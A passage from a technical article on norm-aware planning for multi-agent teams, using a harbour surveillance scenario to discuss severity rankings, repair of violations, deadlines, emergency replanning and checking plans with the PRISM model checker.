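| *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* | Yes | Yes, if nothing is random after the start | One real-valued reward |
| *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | No | No | Lexicographic |
| *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | Preferences over a vector of rewards |
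| Oldenburg and Tan | Yes | No | A cost for each violation |

Of these, only the planner of Gasparini and colleagues combines a strict ranking with several agents and partial views. A learned policy has a further disadvantage when grave violations are rare, because the learner has to experience them. It needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of meeting an event that occurs in one run in a thousand, and about three million for an event that occurs in one run in a million. A planner with a model can calculate the probability of such an event directly, if its sample of belief states includes the situations that lead to it. If the designer has only a simulator, she can start some training runs in dangerous situations, such as three boats inside and nobody monitoring, so that the learner meets them often enough.

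## Planning for recovery from violations

The joint policy also tells the agents what to do after a violation, when the team may still be able to limit the harm. The possibilities depend on the violation:

- The team can soften some violations while they last. Nobody intercepts an intruder, but somebody reports it.
- It can end others by complying again, as when the UAV returns to its watch.
- It can repair some with a later act. A late report tells headquarters about an intruder that has already left.
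- It can't undo the rest. Once an outsider has read a secret document, nothing makes it secret again.

A reward based on states handles softening well. Filing a report moves the team from rank 11 to rank 6, and the planner accepts any number of steps at rank 6 to avoid a single step at rank 11.

The reward also favours ending a violation quickly, because it counts every step spent in violation. If two histories differ only in how long they stay at rank 6, the planner prefers the one with the shorter stay. In the harbour, where interception attempts take two steps and one in five fails, an agent that keeps trying needs 2.5 steps on average to succeed.

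However, repairing a violation quickly does not make up for even one step at a worse rank. Suppose that in one run the team spends all 20 steps at rank 5, with every boat intercepted but nobody monitoring and the UAV exposed. In another, it spends one step at rank 6, because it has reported a boat but not yet intercepted it, and then complies fully for 19 steps. The total rewards are −20ε¹⁰ and −ε⁹ − 19ε¹⁴, so the planner prefers the first run, even though the team never recovers in it.

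Counting violations by severity doesn't change this choice, since only the second run violates O3. The weights calculated earlier for a 20-step run don't change it either, as they give penalties of 860 and 861. A port authority that values quick recovery has to give O3 a lower weight. With a weight of 200, one step without an interception would count for more than four steps in the unwatched, exposed state but less than five.

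The team gets no reward for repairing a violation unless the state contains a record of it. If O3 and O4 apply only while a boat is in the area, the team complies again as soon as the boat leaves, whether or not anyone sends a late report.

When a violation can't be undone, how much it counts depends on how the designer defines the variable. If the variable means "the document is public", then in a 20-step plan a leak at step 5 counts for 16 steps and a leak at step 20 counts for one. The planner can lower the count by delaying the leak, even if the harm is the same. If the variable means "someone leaked the document in this step", every leak counts once. That is usually closer to what the designer wants, but a permanent leak then counts no more than a one-step lapse of the same severity, so she should rank the leak as more severe.

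### How long a violation lasts

Gasparini and colleagues include persistence in a small diagram of the harbour. After an interception, either the UAV's position stays known or the team returns to full compliance, depending on a probability p. They don't give p a value.

Suppose the position stays known with probability 0.9 per step and the UAV reveals it in the first of 20 steps. The expected number of steps in violation is

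1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ = (1 − 0.9²⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.8.

Suppose the UAV could stay hidden instead, but with a small chance that a boat spends one step in the area without anyone intercepting or reporting it. A planner that compares violations level by level reveals the UAV's position however small that chance is and however long the exposure lasts. If the planner uses the weights instead, its choice depends on both. The penalty is 1 for an exposed step and 18,942 for a step with an ignored boat, so the two options have equal expected penalties at the chances below.

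| Probability per step that the position stays known | Expected steps exposed | Chance of an ignored boat at which the options balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 950 |

An ignored boat may also stay for more than one step. In the experiments, a boat inside the area leaves with probability 0.3 per step, so it stays about 3.3 steps on average if nobody interferes. At a persistence of 0.9, this longer stay lowers the balancing chance from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 7,200.

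With the 15 ranks, persistence can reverse the lexicographic planner's choice. While the UAV is exposed, an ignored boat puts the team at rank 12 instead of rank 11. Suppose only the UAV can intercept a boat that is already inside, and it is certain to succeed. If the team has any chance of ignoring another boat during the 8.8 exposed steps, intercepting the first one risks rank 12. If the UAV stays hidden, the team never goes above rank 11, so the planner lets the first boat through. Counting violations by severity avoids this, because exposure then adds only a mild violation to the ignored boat.

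In the diagram, the return to compliance doesn't depend on what the agents do, so they can't plan a recovery. The designer could add an action that helps, such as moving the UAV to a new position. Suppose this takes the UAV off its watch for two steps, during which the helicopter monitors, and lowers the persistence from 0.9 to 0.5. The team then expects two steps in violation of O1 and two in violation of O5, compared with 8.8 violations of O5 if the UAV stays. A planner that counts violations by severity would therefore move the UAV.

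A planner that uses the ranks keeps the team where it is. Moving would violate O1 and O5 together, putting the team at rank 3 for at least one step, while staying put never takes it above rank 2. The ranking therefore discourages any repair that makes matters slightly worse before they get better.

The case for repair also weakens near the end of the run. Moving reduces the expected number of violations from 4.1 to 3.9 with five steps left, but raises it from 3.4 to 3.9 with four left. If the real mission continues after step 20, the designer should add a final penalty for any violation still in progress, equal to the expected penalty for its later steps. A position that stays known with probability 0.9 at each step would add nine further steps of violation on average.

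### Deadlines and the status of norms

Missing a deadline is an event that the next state may not show, since that state may look the same whether a boat has been inside an area for one step or ten. If norms have deadlines, the state must therefore record whether each norm is pending, violated or repaired.

Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, describe a language called còir that keeps such a record. Each norm specifies what activates it, what cancels it, what the agents must achieve or avoid and, for obligations, a deadline. In their version of the harbour, the team has three steps to intercept a detected boat. If it fails, it has another three to report the boat to headquarters. At every step, a monitoring program does the following:

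1. It removes duties that the agents have fulfilled or that no longer apply.
2. It checks the remaining norms for violations.
3. It activates new duties, including those that follow from a recorded violation.

The program may have to repeat these steps, because a new duty can be violated as soon as it arises. Each pending duty has its own timer. Recording the clock time instead would produce infinitely many states, since the clock never returns to an earlier value.

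Tracking three possible statuses for each of five norms multiplies the number of states by up to 3⁵ = 243. If every pending norm also has a timer with three possible values, each norm has five possible values and the bound rises to 5⁵ = 3,125. Separate records for each boat would increase it further.

Many combinations never occur, and Gasparini and colleagues generate only those the team can reach. In their 2016 experiments with four norms, the number of states grew as follows.

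| Agents / boats | States without norm status | States with norm status | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 223 | 2,128 | 9.5 times |
| 2 / 3 | 781 | 28,360 | 36 times |
| 3 / 2 | 1,141 | 8,445 | 7.4 times |

The third boat adds far more than the third agent, as one would expect when each boat brings its own duties.

Longer deadlines also make model checking slower. In the còir experiments, a model checker took 25 hours and explored 870,165 states for three agents, two boats and three-step deadlines. With one-step deadlines, it took 16 minutes and explored 75,245 states. The designer can often greatly reduce the checking time by using longer time steps or rounding deadlines.

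Deadlines can also reward waiting. The duty to intercept lapses when the boat leaves the area. At the departure rate used above, about 34% (0.7³) of ignored boats are still inside after three steps, and about 12% after six. A team that does nothing therefore avoids any violation with about two boats in three. If the harm begins when the boat enters, the designer needs a second norm that counts every step before interception, perhaps with a lower severity.

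She must also decide how often a missed deadline counts. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents a programming language for single agents that weigh their goals against norms and sanctions. An agent incurs one sanction for missing an obligation's deadline, but a sanction each time it breaks a prohibition. In the paper's example, a conference blacklists a reviewer who hasn't returned a review by the deadline. If blacklisting is the only consequence, a reviewer who is one day late has no further reason to write the review. A harbour team with a one-off penalty for missing the interception deadline would have the same problem with a boat that was still inside. The designer can solve this by having the violation activate a new duty to intercept.

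### What a repair should do to the record

Recording violations raises the question of whether a repair should clear the record. If repair clears it completely, a plan that violates a norm and then repairs the violation ranks no worse than one that complies. If repair leaves the record unchanged, the team has no reason to repair anything.

Suppose a violation begins in the first of 20 steps and has a penalty of 1 per step, and the team can repair it after three steps. The table compares four rules.

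| Effect of repair on the record | Comply | Violate and repair | Violate and never repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cancels the whole penalty | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Repair stops further penalties | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Repair changes nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Initial charge of 5; repair stops further penalties | 0 | 8 | 25 |

The last rule gives the team a reason both to avoid the violation and to repair it quickly. The initial charge represents harm that repair can't undo, so it should be larger when the repair is less complete. Under a lexicographic objective, the charge and the penalties per step should be on the same level. If the penalties are on a lower level, the planner will choose one violation that the team never repairs over two that it repairs immediately.

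The designer should not reward the team for repairs. If the reward for a repair were 5 and the penalty for the violation only 3, the team would gain 2 each time it broke the norm and then repaired the violation.

The 2022 paper *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* shows how a learning agent can end up with no reason to repair a violation. The agent ought to do *a* and, if it doesn't, ought to do *b*, but it can also do *c*. Doing *b* breaks only the first duty, while doing *c* breaks both, but the agent receives the same punishment in either case. The paper suggests grading the penalty by how much of the normative system the agent violates. The severity ranking already does this for violations in the same state, since {O3} ranks above {O3, O4}. Handling a repair that comes later also requires the status record.

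A single status may not be enough if agents can break the same norm repeatedly. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) compares the number of repairs along a path with the number of violations still awaiting repair. If the team misses two boats and sends one late report, one violation still needs repair. A planner needs a counter for this, or a separate record for each boat, and both enlarge the state space.

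The designer also has to say which acts count as repairs. LegalRuleML, a language for representing legal rules, has separate statements for penalties and for reparations, which link a penalty to a rule. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) explains that a violation need not end the interaction, because a penalty can compensate for it. But *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) points out that a duty triggered by a violation doesn't always compensate for it in law. For example, reporting an intruder helps headquarters respond but doesn't replace the interception, so it should fulfil O4 without clearing the violation of O3.

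Some recent formal work does not yet cover repair. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) describes how actions create obligations and change their status in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and change. It lists explicit records of violations and the secondary duties that violations trigger as future work.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A team can respond to a violation only if one of its members notices it. Suppose the UAV is monitoring an area and has a 0.75 probability of seeing a boat there at each step, while the helicopter is in the same area but not monitoring and has a 0.15 probability. If their observations are independent, both miss the boat in 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%, of steps.

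If successive steps are independent too, the chance that both agents fail to detect the boat three times in a row is about 1%. If neither is monitoring, the chance is 38%. A gap in surveillance is therefore much more serious under a three-step deadline than its severity rank indicates, because it also prevents the team from meeting its more important duties. The planner accounts for this if its model includes the detection probabilities. Fog would make the real figures worse, since it could keep both agents from detecting the boat for several steps in a row.

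In the 2016 model of Gasparini and colleagues, agents can't consult the norm record. Their observations depend only on the physical state, so an agent has to infer from its own history whether a deadline has passed.

An agent may not know whether a repair has worked. The observations described for the 2017 experiments are the locations of boats and agents, and one report in five fails. Without confirmation from headquarters, an agent must decide whether to report again. A second attempt lowers the chance that no report arrives from 20% to 4%, but it occupies the agent for two more steps. If headquarters can acknowledge reports, the designer should add the acknowledgement to the agent's observations. The designer should also allow more than two policies per step, because one bit of memory can't record both whether the agent has seen a boat and whether its report has arrived.

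The designer could instead write the duty so that it begins only when someone notices the violation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) describes a legal example in which the second duty also falls on a different party. Under the European Union's AI Act, a notifying authority designates organisations called notified bodies. If the authority concludes that a notified body is failing to meet its obligations, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

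This is fair to an authority that couldn't have known about the failure, but as a planning objective it would reward the team for not looking, as the later wording of O3 would. The designer should therefore base O4 on whether the boat is there.

Agents may also be unsure how serious a failure was. In *Planning under Uncertain Failure Severity*, a poster with preliminary results, Winqvist, Gautier and Tumova study an agent that crosses hazardous ground and receives only a noisy indication of each failure's severity. Severity accumulates, and immediately after a failure the agent can pay an expert to tell it the total. Their algorithm estimates whether the answer is worth the price, and they compare this approach with always asking and never asking. The harbour UAV could use a similar method after an interception. At a persistence of 0.9, the chance that its position is still known falls to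 about one half after six or seven steps, and asking headquarters might then spare it an unnecessary move.

### Repair and emergency planning

Some earlier planners for single agents include repair. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, treats norms as rules that agents can break, gives each norm a life cycle with repair and timeouts, and adds repair norms to the planning problem. She tests the approach on a pizza delivery agent subject to traffic laws.

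A planner of this kind could require every plan to end with no duties pending and all violations dealt with. This works if actions are reliable and every violation can be repaired. In the harbour, any number of reports may fail, so no plan could guarantee such an ending. The planner should instead penalise violations that are still open at the end of the run.

According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), the approach of Panagiotidi and her co-authors handles compliance and replanning as the agent goes along, but requires heavy computation for each step of the plan. The paper also describes a 2015 planner by Shams and colleagues, which balances compliance against punishment, as not robust to plan failure.

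Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, replan for an agent that has already learned a policy and then has to follow a new norm. Retraining could take too long, so a separate program changes the agent's next actions. The program uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. It works as follows:

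1. It receives the current state and the learned policy's ranking of the available actions.
2. It generates possible sequences of up to k actions.
3. It checks each sequence against every way the environment might behave.
4. It looks for a sequence that avoids further violations in all of these cases or, if there is none, keeps the penalty low.
5. Among equally good sequences, it prefers the one closest to the learned policy.
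6. The agent carries out the first action or two, and the program plans again.

To save time, the program can ignore everything outside a window around the agent. In the experiments, Adam and Eiter combined rewards and penalties in one score instead of always giving the norm priority, so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when full compliance was impossible.

The method was tested on two games. In Gardener, the agent crosses a grid and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. In Pacman, a new norm forbids the agent to eat ghosts. The table shows averages per run on the 100 × 100 Gardener grid and the largest Pacman maze. The window extends five cells from the agent, except in the game with frogs, where it extends three.

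| Result | Learned policy alone | Planning 1 step ahead | Planning 6 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants killed, no frogs in the game | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Plants and frogs killed | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Pacman games won | 81% | 78% | 88% |

In Pacman, planning one step ahead prevented nearly all violations, and longer plans mainly helped the agent win. The agent's average score still fell from 2,581 to 2,212 because eating ghosts earns points. Every configuration averaged at most 54 milliseconds per plan.

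Planning was slower with frogs, because the program had to consider all their possible moves. Six-step plans took 1.4 seconds per step with the smaller window and 6.5 seconds with the larger one. The larger window didn't reduce the number of deaths. Carrying out two actions before planning again roughly halved the average time and made little difference to compliance.

A third test applied the method to a network router that stores copies of popular content. One norm forbade keeping low-priority content too long, and another forbade deleting high-priority content too soon. Violations of the second norm fell to zero in four of five scenarios. In the other, they fell only from 95 to 88 because requests for high-priority content filled the storage. The router could not comply fully, like the harbour team when it had two agents for three boats.

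The method prevents further violations but does nothing about earlier ones. It also plans for a single agent and assumes that a violation has already triggered the program, so it does not address how to detect one.

Its use of the worst case would also cause a problem in the harbour. Any interception or report may fail, so in the worst case every attempt fails and the boats stay. All policies then have the same worst-case total for O3 and O4, and the planner would need probabilities to rank a policy that responds to boats above one that ignores them.

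Agents that replan separately could also lose their coordination. If the UAV and the helicopter each notice the same boat and compute a new plan, both may go after it and leave the area unwatched. The designer can avoid this by computing joint policies in advance for a few emergencies, such as the loss of the patrol boat, and having headquarters broadcast a signal to switch. The harbour planner needed about 24 seconds for two agents and three boats, so preparing several policies is feasible. An agent could miss the signal and continue with the old policy while another follows the emergency one, so the model must include that possibility.

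## Checking the ranking and the plan

A reviewer approving a plan should check the norms first, because an error in them carries over into the ranking and the joint policy.

### Faults in the norms

Some faults can be found by program. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool for SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), which have the form "when this happens, do that". The tool looks for five faults:

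- vacuous conflict: triggering the rule leads to a violation in every situation;
- situational conflict: triggering it leads to a violation in some situations;
- redundancy: removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour;
- excessive restriction: the rules prevent something the system is meant to do;
- insufficiency: agents can follow every rule and still do something undesirable.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving vacuous conflicts before situational ones, because any situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule is also a situational conflict. It recommends resolving redundancies last.

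Situational conflicts are easy to miss when reading norms, especially those with deadlines. In an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), one rule requires a robot to open a curtain within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening it for the next 30 minutes. Each rule is reasonable, but the robot can no longer obey both. The tool also identifies the rules that clash. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), it traces a blocked controller to two rules about tracking a patient outdoors, one of which applies when the patient's consent changes during tracking. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) points out that rules can come from ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users, and identifying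 the clashing rules helps when all of them have contributed.

By these definitions, the harbour's contrary-to-duty norms are faulty. O4 applies only when the team violates O3, so it is in vacuous conflict. It is also redundant, because a team that obeys O3 also obeys O4. O2 has the same two faults in relation to O1. If a reviewer deleted O2 and O4 for these reasons, six ranks would remain (if O3 stayed above O1 and O5), and a boat that someone reported would rank the same as one that everybody ignored.

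The reviewer should accept such a warning if the only other norm involved is the primary duty. The tool's test for situational conflicts starts from histories without violations, so it can't find clashes between duties that apply after a violation. The reviewer can find those by removing the primary duty from the list and running the test again.

A norm can pass all these tests and still mean something other than its author intended. Gasparini and colleagues tried to write a duty for exactly one agent to intercept each boat by a deadline. They used a model checker to test whether the norm was always violated when the UAV and the helicopter both intercepted a boat, and found that it wasn't. If the UAV started first, the norm counted as fulfilled at that moment, and the helicopter could join later without violating anything. The correct version needs two norms, a duty to have someone intercept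 before the deadline and a prohibition on a second interceptor.

To test for insufficiency, the port authority can list the outcomes it wants to avoid, and the reviewer can check whether each one violates some norm. An undetected intruder would fail this check under the later wording of O3.

### Testing the severity order

The reviewer should ask the people responsible which situations are worse before showing them the rank table, since they may just agree with the table if they see it first. The harbour's 15 ranks need 17 questions, one for each of the 14 boundaries between neighbouring ranks and one for each of the three ties.

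The next test is to leave out each of the harbour's four direct severity statements in turn and recalculate the ranks. The calculation gives:

| Statement removed | Number of ranks | Best rank that violates O3 | Best rank that violates O4 | Violation sets that change rank (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 11 | – |
| O3 is worse than O2 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| O4 is worse than O2 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
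| O2 is worse than O1 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| O2 is worse than O5 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

In the fourth row, removing the statement that O2 is worse than O1 changes the ranking, which is surprising because no comparison between two worlds weighs O2 against O1. The program needs that statement to derive that O3 and O4 are worse than O1, because the other statements only place them below O2. Without it, a boat that is only reported moves to rank 3, ahead of an intercepted boat with nobody monitoring. If the designer had also stated directly that O3 and O4 are worse than O1, the removal would not change the ranking. Designers should therefore state important comparisons directly, even when they seem to follow from others.

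Deleting a rank moves up all the ranks below it, so a changed rank number isn't always a problem. The reviewer should look for pairs of worlds that swap places or become tied.

### Severity ranges and the model checker

To use the ranking in a model checker, Gasparini and colleagues define a severity range for each norm. The range of a norm contains all the worlds that rank better than the best world violating it. The name is easy to misread, because the range of O5 contains no violations of O5. By calculation, the ranges are:

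| Norm | Best rank that violates it | Ranks in its range | Situations in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1, O5 | 2 | 1 | Full compliance |
| O2 | 4 | 1–3 | Boat intercepted, area monitored |
| O3 | 6 | 1–5 | Boat intercepted |
| O4 | 11 | 1–10 | Boat intercepted or reported |

The 2015 paper's threshold of 10 for O4 is one too low, so the range would leave out rank 10, where somebody has reported the boat. The model checker might then find no way for the team to reach a goal without violating O4, even though one exists.

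The paper uses PRISM, a program for checking models with random behaviour. The encoding has four parts:

1. One true-or-false variable for each proposition, such as i_h for "the helicopter intercepts".
2. Formulas L1 to L15, each listing the worlds at one rank.
3. A formula, ideality_level, that returns the current rank, and one for each range, such as severity_O3 = ideality_level < 6.
4. Commands that change the variables while keeping the system within the possible worlds.

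A typical query has the form

E [ range U (goal ∧ range) ].

E means "on at least one path", and U means "until". PRISM's *Property Specification* defines "a U b" as true for a path if b holds in some state and a holds in every state before it. So the query is true if at least one path reaches the goal and stays in the range up to and including the goal state.

"False" is more informative than "true" here because it rules out every plan, even if the team is lucky. "True" may depend on every interception succeeding and every boat leaving at the right time.

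### A query that is always false

The first sample query in the 2015 paper is

E [ severity_O5 U (¬(i_u ∨ i_h ∨ i_b ∨ rep) ∧ severity_O5) ].

Gasparini and colleagues describe the query as testing whether the system can reach a world where a boat is neither intercepted nor reported, while staying in the range of O5. That range contains only rank 1, where the team complies with every norm. The target world violates O3 and O4, so its rank is 11 or worse. No world meets both conditions, so the query is false in every model, even one where all three agents have flown home. The result therefore doesn't show that every boat is intercepted or reported.

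Leaving the range out of the target gives a query that can be true or false:

E [ severity_O5 U ¬(i_u ∨ i_h ∨ i_b ∨ rep) ].

In the paper's model, the team can go from full compliance to ignoring a boat in one step. This can happen if the run starts with the patrol boat intercepting and the UAV monitoring unseen. One printed command switches the helicopter's interception on or off. Switching it on ends the patrol boat's interception, and the team still complies fully. Switching it off again leaves nobody intercepting or reporting, so the team drops from rank 1 to rank 11. An operator therefore can't count on seeing a mild violation before a serious one.

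Before running any query, the reviewer should check in the rank table that at least one world satisfies the target. It also helps to check that the range excludes only what it is meant to. Gasparini and colleagues suggest testing whether the team can intercept four boats without ever leaving the area unwatched. The range of O2 would be wrong for this test because it also excludes every state with a boat that nobody is intercepting, and a boat that has just entered may well not be intercepted yet. Replacing the range with "m_u ∨ m_h" tests the intended condition.

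To find out how a plan can go wrong, the reviewer can use a query of the form A [ G condition ], where A means "on every path" and G means "always". If the query is false, the program returns a path to a state that breaks the condition, according to PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties*. The port authority can then read that path step by step.

### Measuring the plan

When a plan's actions can fail, almost any violation is possible, so the reviewer needs to know how probable each one is. The 2015 model can't be used to calculate this because it gives all transitions the same probability. The designer has to build a second model from the planner's transition and observation probabilities and fix each agent's policy in it.

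The result is an ordinary Markov chain if its state also records the time step and which policy each agent is currently following. The 2016 harbour with two agents and three boats had 781 states without norm records. With 20 time steps and two policies per agent, this gives at most 781 × 20 × 4 = 62,480 states, few enough to calculate the results exactly. PRISM accepts such models, but if a state has no defined transition, the program by default keeps the system there forever and prints a warning. The reviewer shouldn't ignore this warning, since staying in that state can distort the time spent at a rank.

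The main results to report are the probability of reaching each rank and the expected number of steps spent there. For rank 11, the queries are:

- P=? [ F<=20 ideality_level=11 ] for the probability of reaching it within 20 steps;
- R{"rank11"}=? [ C<=20 ] for the expected steps, where "rank11" gives a reward of 1 for each step at that rank.

Both figures are necessary. The published value for two agents probably means an average of 5.9 steps at rank 11, which could be about six steps in nearly every run or ten steps in six runs out of ten. The reviewer should also ask for the expected violations of each norm, since one rank can combine several norms.

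If the model is too large for an exact calculation, the designer can simulate the plan, but a violation that never occurs in 3,000 runs could still have a probability of about 0.1%.

### What to compare it with

A team whose agents have separate views cannot do better than a team that sees everything and decides as one, so the best possible value for that fully informed team is an upper bound. Gasparini and colleagues already compute this value to select critical states, so reporting it takes little extra work. If even the fully informed team often ignores boats, the harbour needs more agents. If it almost never does, the loss comes from the limited views or from the planner. Planning again with better detection in the model helps show which.

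With a lexicographic reward, the bound applies to the worst rank first, so a plan that does worse at that rank may do better than the bound at milder ranks. To get a separate bound for each rank, the designer can leave the agents' choices open and calculate the minimum probability, for example with Pmin=? [ F<=20 ideality_level>=11 ].

The bound matters in the harbour because a boat may count as unanswered from the moment it enters until somebody responds. In each run, three boats that came and went freely would cause about 4.5 steps with a new arrival. On the same reading of the published values, the plan for three agents and three boats spends about 4.7 steps at rank 11, so it could be close to the best possible. But successful interceptions may reduce new arrivals, and then more of the 4.7 steps would be avoidable. The article doesn't report the bound, so readers can't tell how close the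 plan is to the best possible.

If the UAV in the 2018 experiment monitored from the first step and the team ignored every boat, three boats would, by calculation, put the team at rank 11 for about 11 of the 20 steps. On the same reading, the team's value would be about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with −5.9 × 10⁻²⁰ for the planned two-agent team and −0.91 for the random one. A team that never responds to a boat would beat random actions by almost as much as the plan does. The plan halves the time that boats go unanswered, but the published comparison doesn't show this.

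The reviewer should also ask for a plan computed with the same solver but using ordinary penalties. Either minus the rank or a weighted count of violations is a suitable penalty. Each plan will tend to look best on its own objective, so the reviewer should compare them all on the probabilities and expected steps. If a penalty-based plan matches the lexicographic one at the severe ranks and is better elsewhere, the designer should probably use it.

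### Wrong probabilities

A real port would have to estimate the model's probabilities. To see how much an error in these estimates matters, the designer should keep the plan fixed and change the probabilities. Computing a new plan for each change would hide the effect of the error, because the real agents will carry out the old plan.

Small errors can greatly change how often the rare situations that matter most occur. If boats enter with probability 0.2 per step instead of 0.11, the long-run share of time with all three inside rises from 1.9% to 6.4%. Tests should vary detection and interception rates together as well as separately, since bad weather would probably lower both.

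PRISM also supports models in which a probability is an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.9 for a successful interception, and can calculate the worst result within the intervals. The probability may take its worst value at every step, so the result can be too pessimistic if the true rate is unknown but constant.

The comparison between plans needs the same test, because if two plans differ only slightly at the worst rank, a small change in the detection rate could reverse the choice between them.

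### An agent that fails or ignores the plan

If each of three agents is independently unavailable in 5% of runs, at least one is unavailable in about 14% of runs. Tests with the full team don't cover those runs.

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study systems in which only some agents comply with the norms. In their model, each transition belongs to one agent, and the norms forbid some transitions. Only the forbidden transitions of agents that comply are removed. A group is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the other agents do. It is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply. The system's resilience is the largest number of agents that can break the norms without defeating the objective, whichever agents they are.

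In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three computers:

- a needs the printer and a computer;
- b needs the printer and a scanner;
- c needs a scanner and a computer;
- d needs a scanner.

A norm requires each agent to release its equipment after it has held everything it needs at the same time, so that every agent keeps getting its turn, which is the objective. Compliance by agents a and b is necessary because either could hold on to the only printer. It isn't sufficient, since c and d could keep both scanners, but compliance by a, b and either c or d is. The resilience is 0. If a leaves, compliance by any two of the remaining three agents is sufficient, and the resilience rises to 1.

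Checking whether a group is sufficient is hard in general, because compliance by additional agents can make an objective fail if it only requires something to be possible. For objectives that must hold on every path, such as "no boat is ever ignored", Ågotnes and colleagues show that it is enough to test the case where only that group complies. For large teams, *Big, but not unruly* (2014) presents a related logic whose checking time grows only polynomially with the number of agents, if the agents are interchangeable in the underlying model.

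These definitions need one change for the harbour, because actions there can fail. No group can guarantee that a boat is never ignored, so the resilience is undefined. The port authority could instead set a limit on the probability of reaching rank 11 or worse. The resilience is then the largest number of agents that can fail, in any combination, without the probability exceeding that limit.

For each agent, the designer should run at least these tests while the others follow their policies:

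1. The agent does nothing from the start.
2. It stops halfway through the run.
3. It repeats one action, such as monitoring.
4. It does whatever causes the most harm.

For the last test, she leaves that agent's actions open and calculates `Pmax=? [ F<=20 ideality_level>=11 ]`. This calculation assumes the agent can see the whole situation, so it overstates the harm a real agent could do. If the other agents may also change their behaviour in response, the problem becomes a game. PRISM's extension for games calculates what one player can ensure whatever the others do.

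She should run the first test twice, once with the failure unannounced and once with a policy computed for the smaller team. The difference between the results shows how much the team would gain from a signal that an agent is out of service. If people can override the plan, as a helicopter crew might, the log should record what an agent did separately from the judgement of why, as in the architecture of Slavkovik and colleagues, who treat some disobedience as a sign that the norms need reform.

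### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Step | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft | The planner finds no admissible plan | A hard constraint on an outcome that no agent can guarantee | Make it soft |
| Hard and soft | Two agents never go after the same boat, even when it would help | An operating procedure coded as a causal fact | Write it as a norm |
| Norms | Some situation counts as a violation whatever the team does | An exception missing from the primary duty | Add it to that duty's condition |
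| Norms | The team scores better by looking less | A duty that begins only on detection | Make it depend on whether the boat is there |
| Ranking | A serious violation has a mild rank | A norm missing from the severity order | Compare it directly with the others |
| Ranking | Removing one statement moves many ranks | Comparisons that rely on a single link | State the important ones separately |
| Reward | The UAV lets a boat through to avoid a failed interception | Every rank treated as a separate level | Count violations by severity |
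| Reward | Tiny risks decide everything | Exact ties are rare | Allow slack or use weights |
| Policy | Agents respond in the same way to different sightings | Too few policies kept per step | Keep more |
| Policy | Two agents pursue each other's nearest boat | A search that improves one agent at a time | Restart it from other policies |
| Recovery | The team never repairs a violation | Repair doesn't reduce the penalty | Record repairs and stop the penalty |
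| Recovery | The team stops repairing near the end | The horizon cuts off later harm | Add a final penalty |
| Checking | A query is false in every model | No world satisfies the target | Check the target against the rank table |
| Checking | One silent failure ruins the plan | The other agents rely on the missing one | Prepare emergency policies and a signal |
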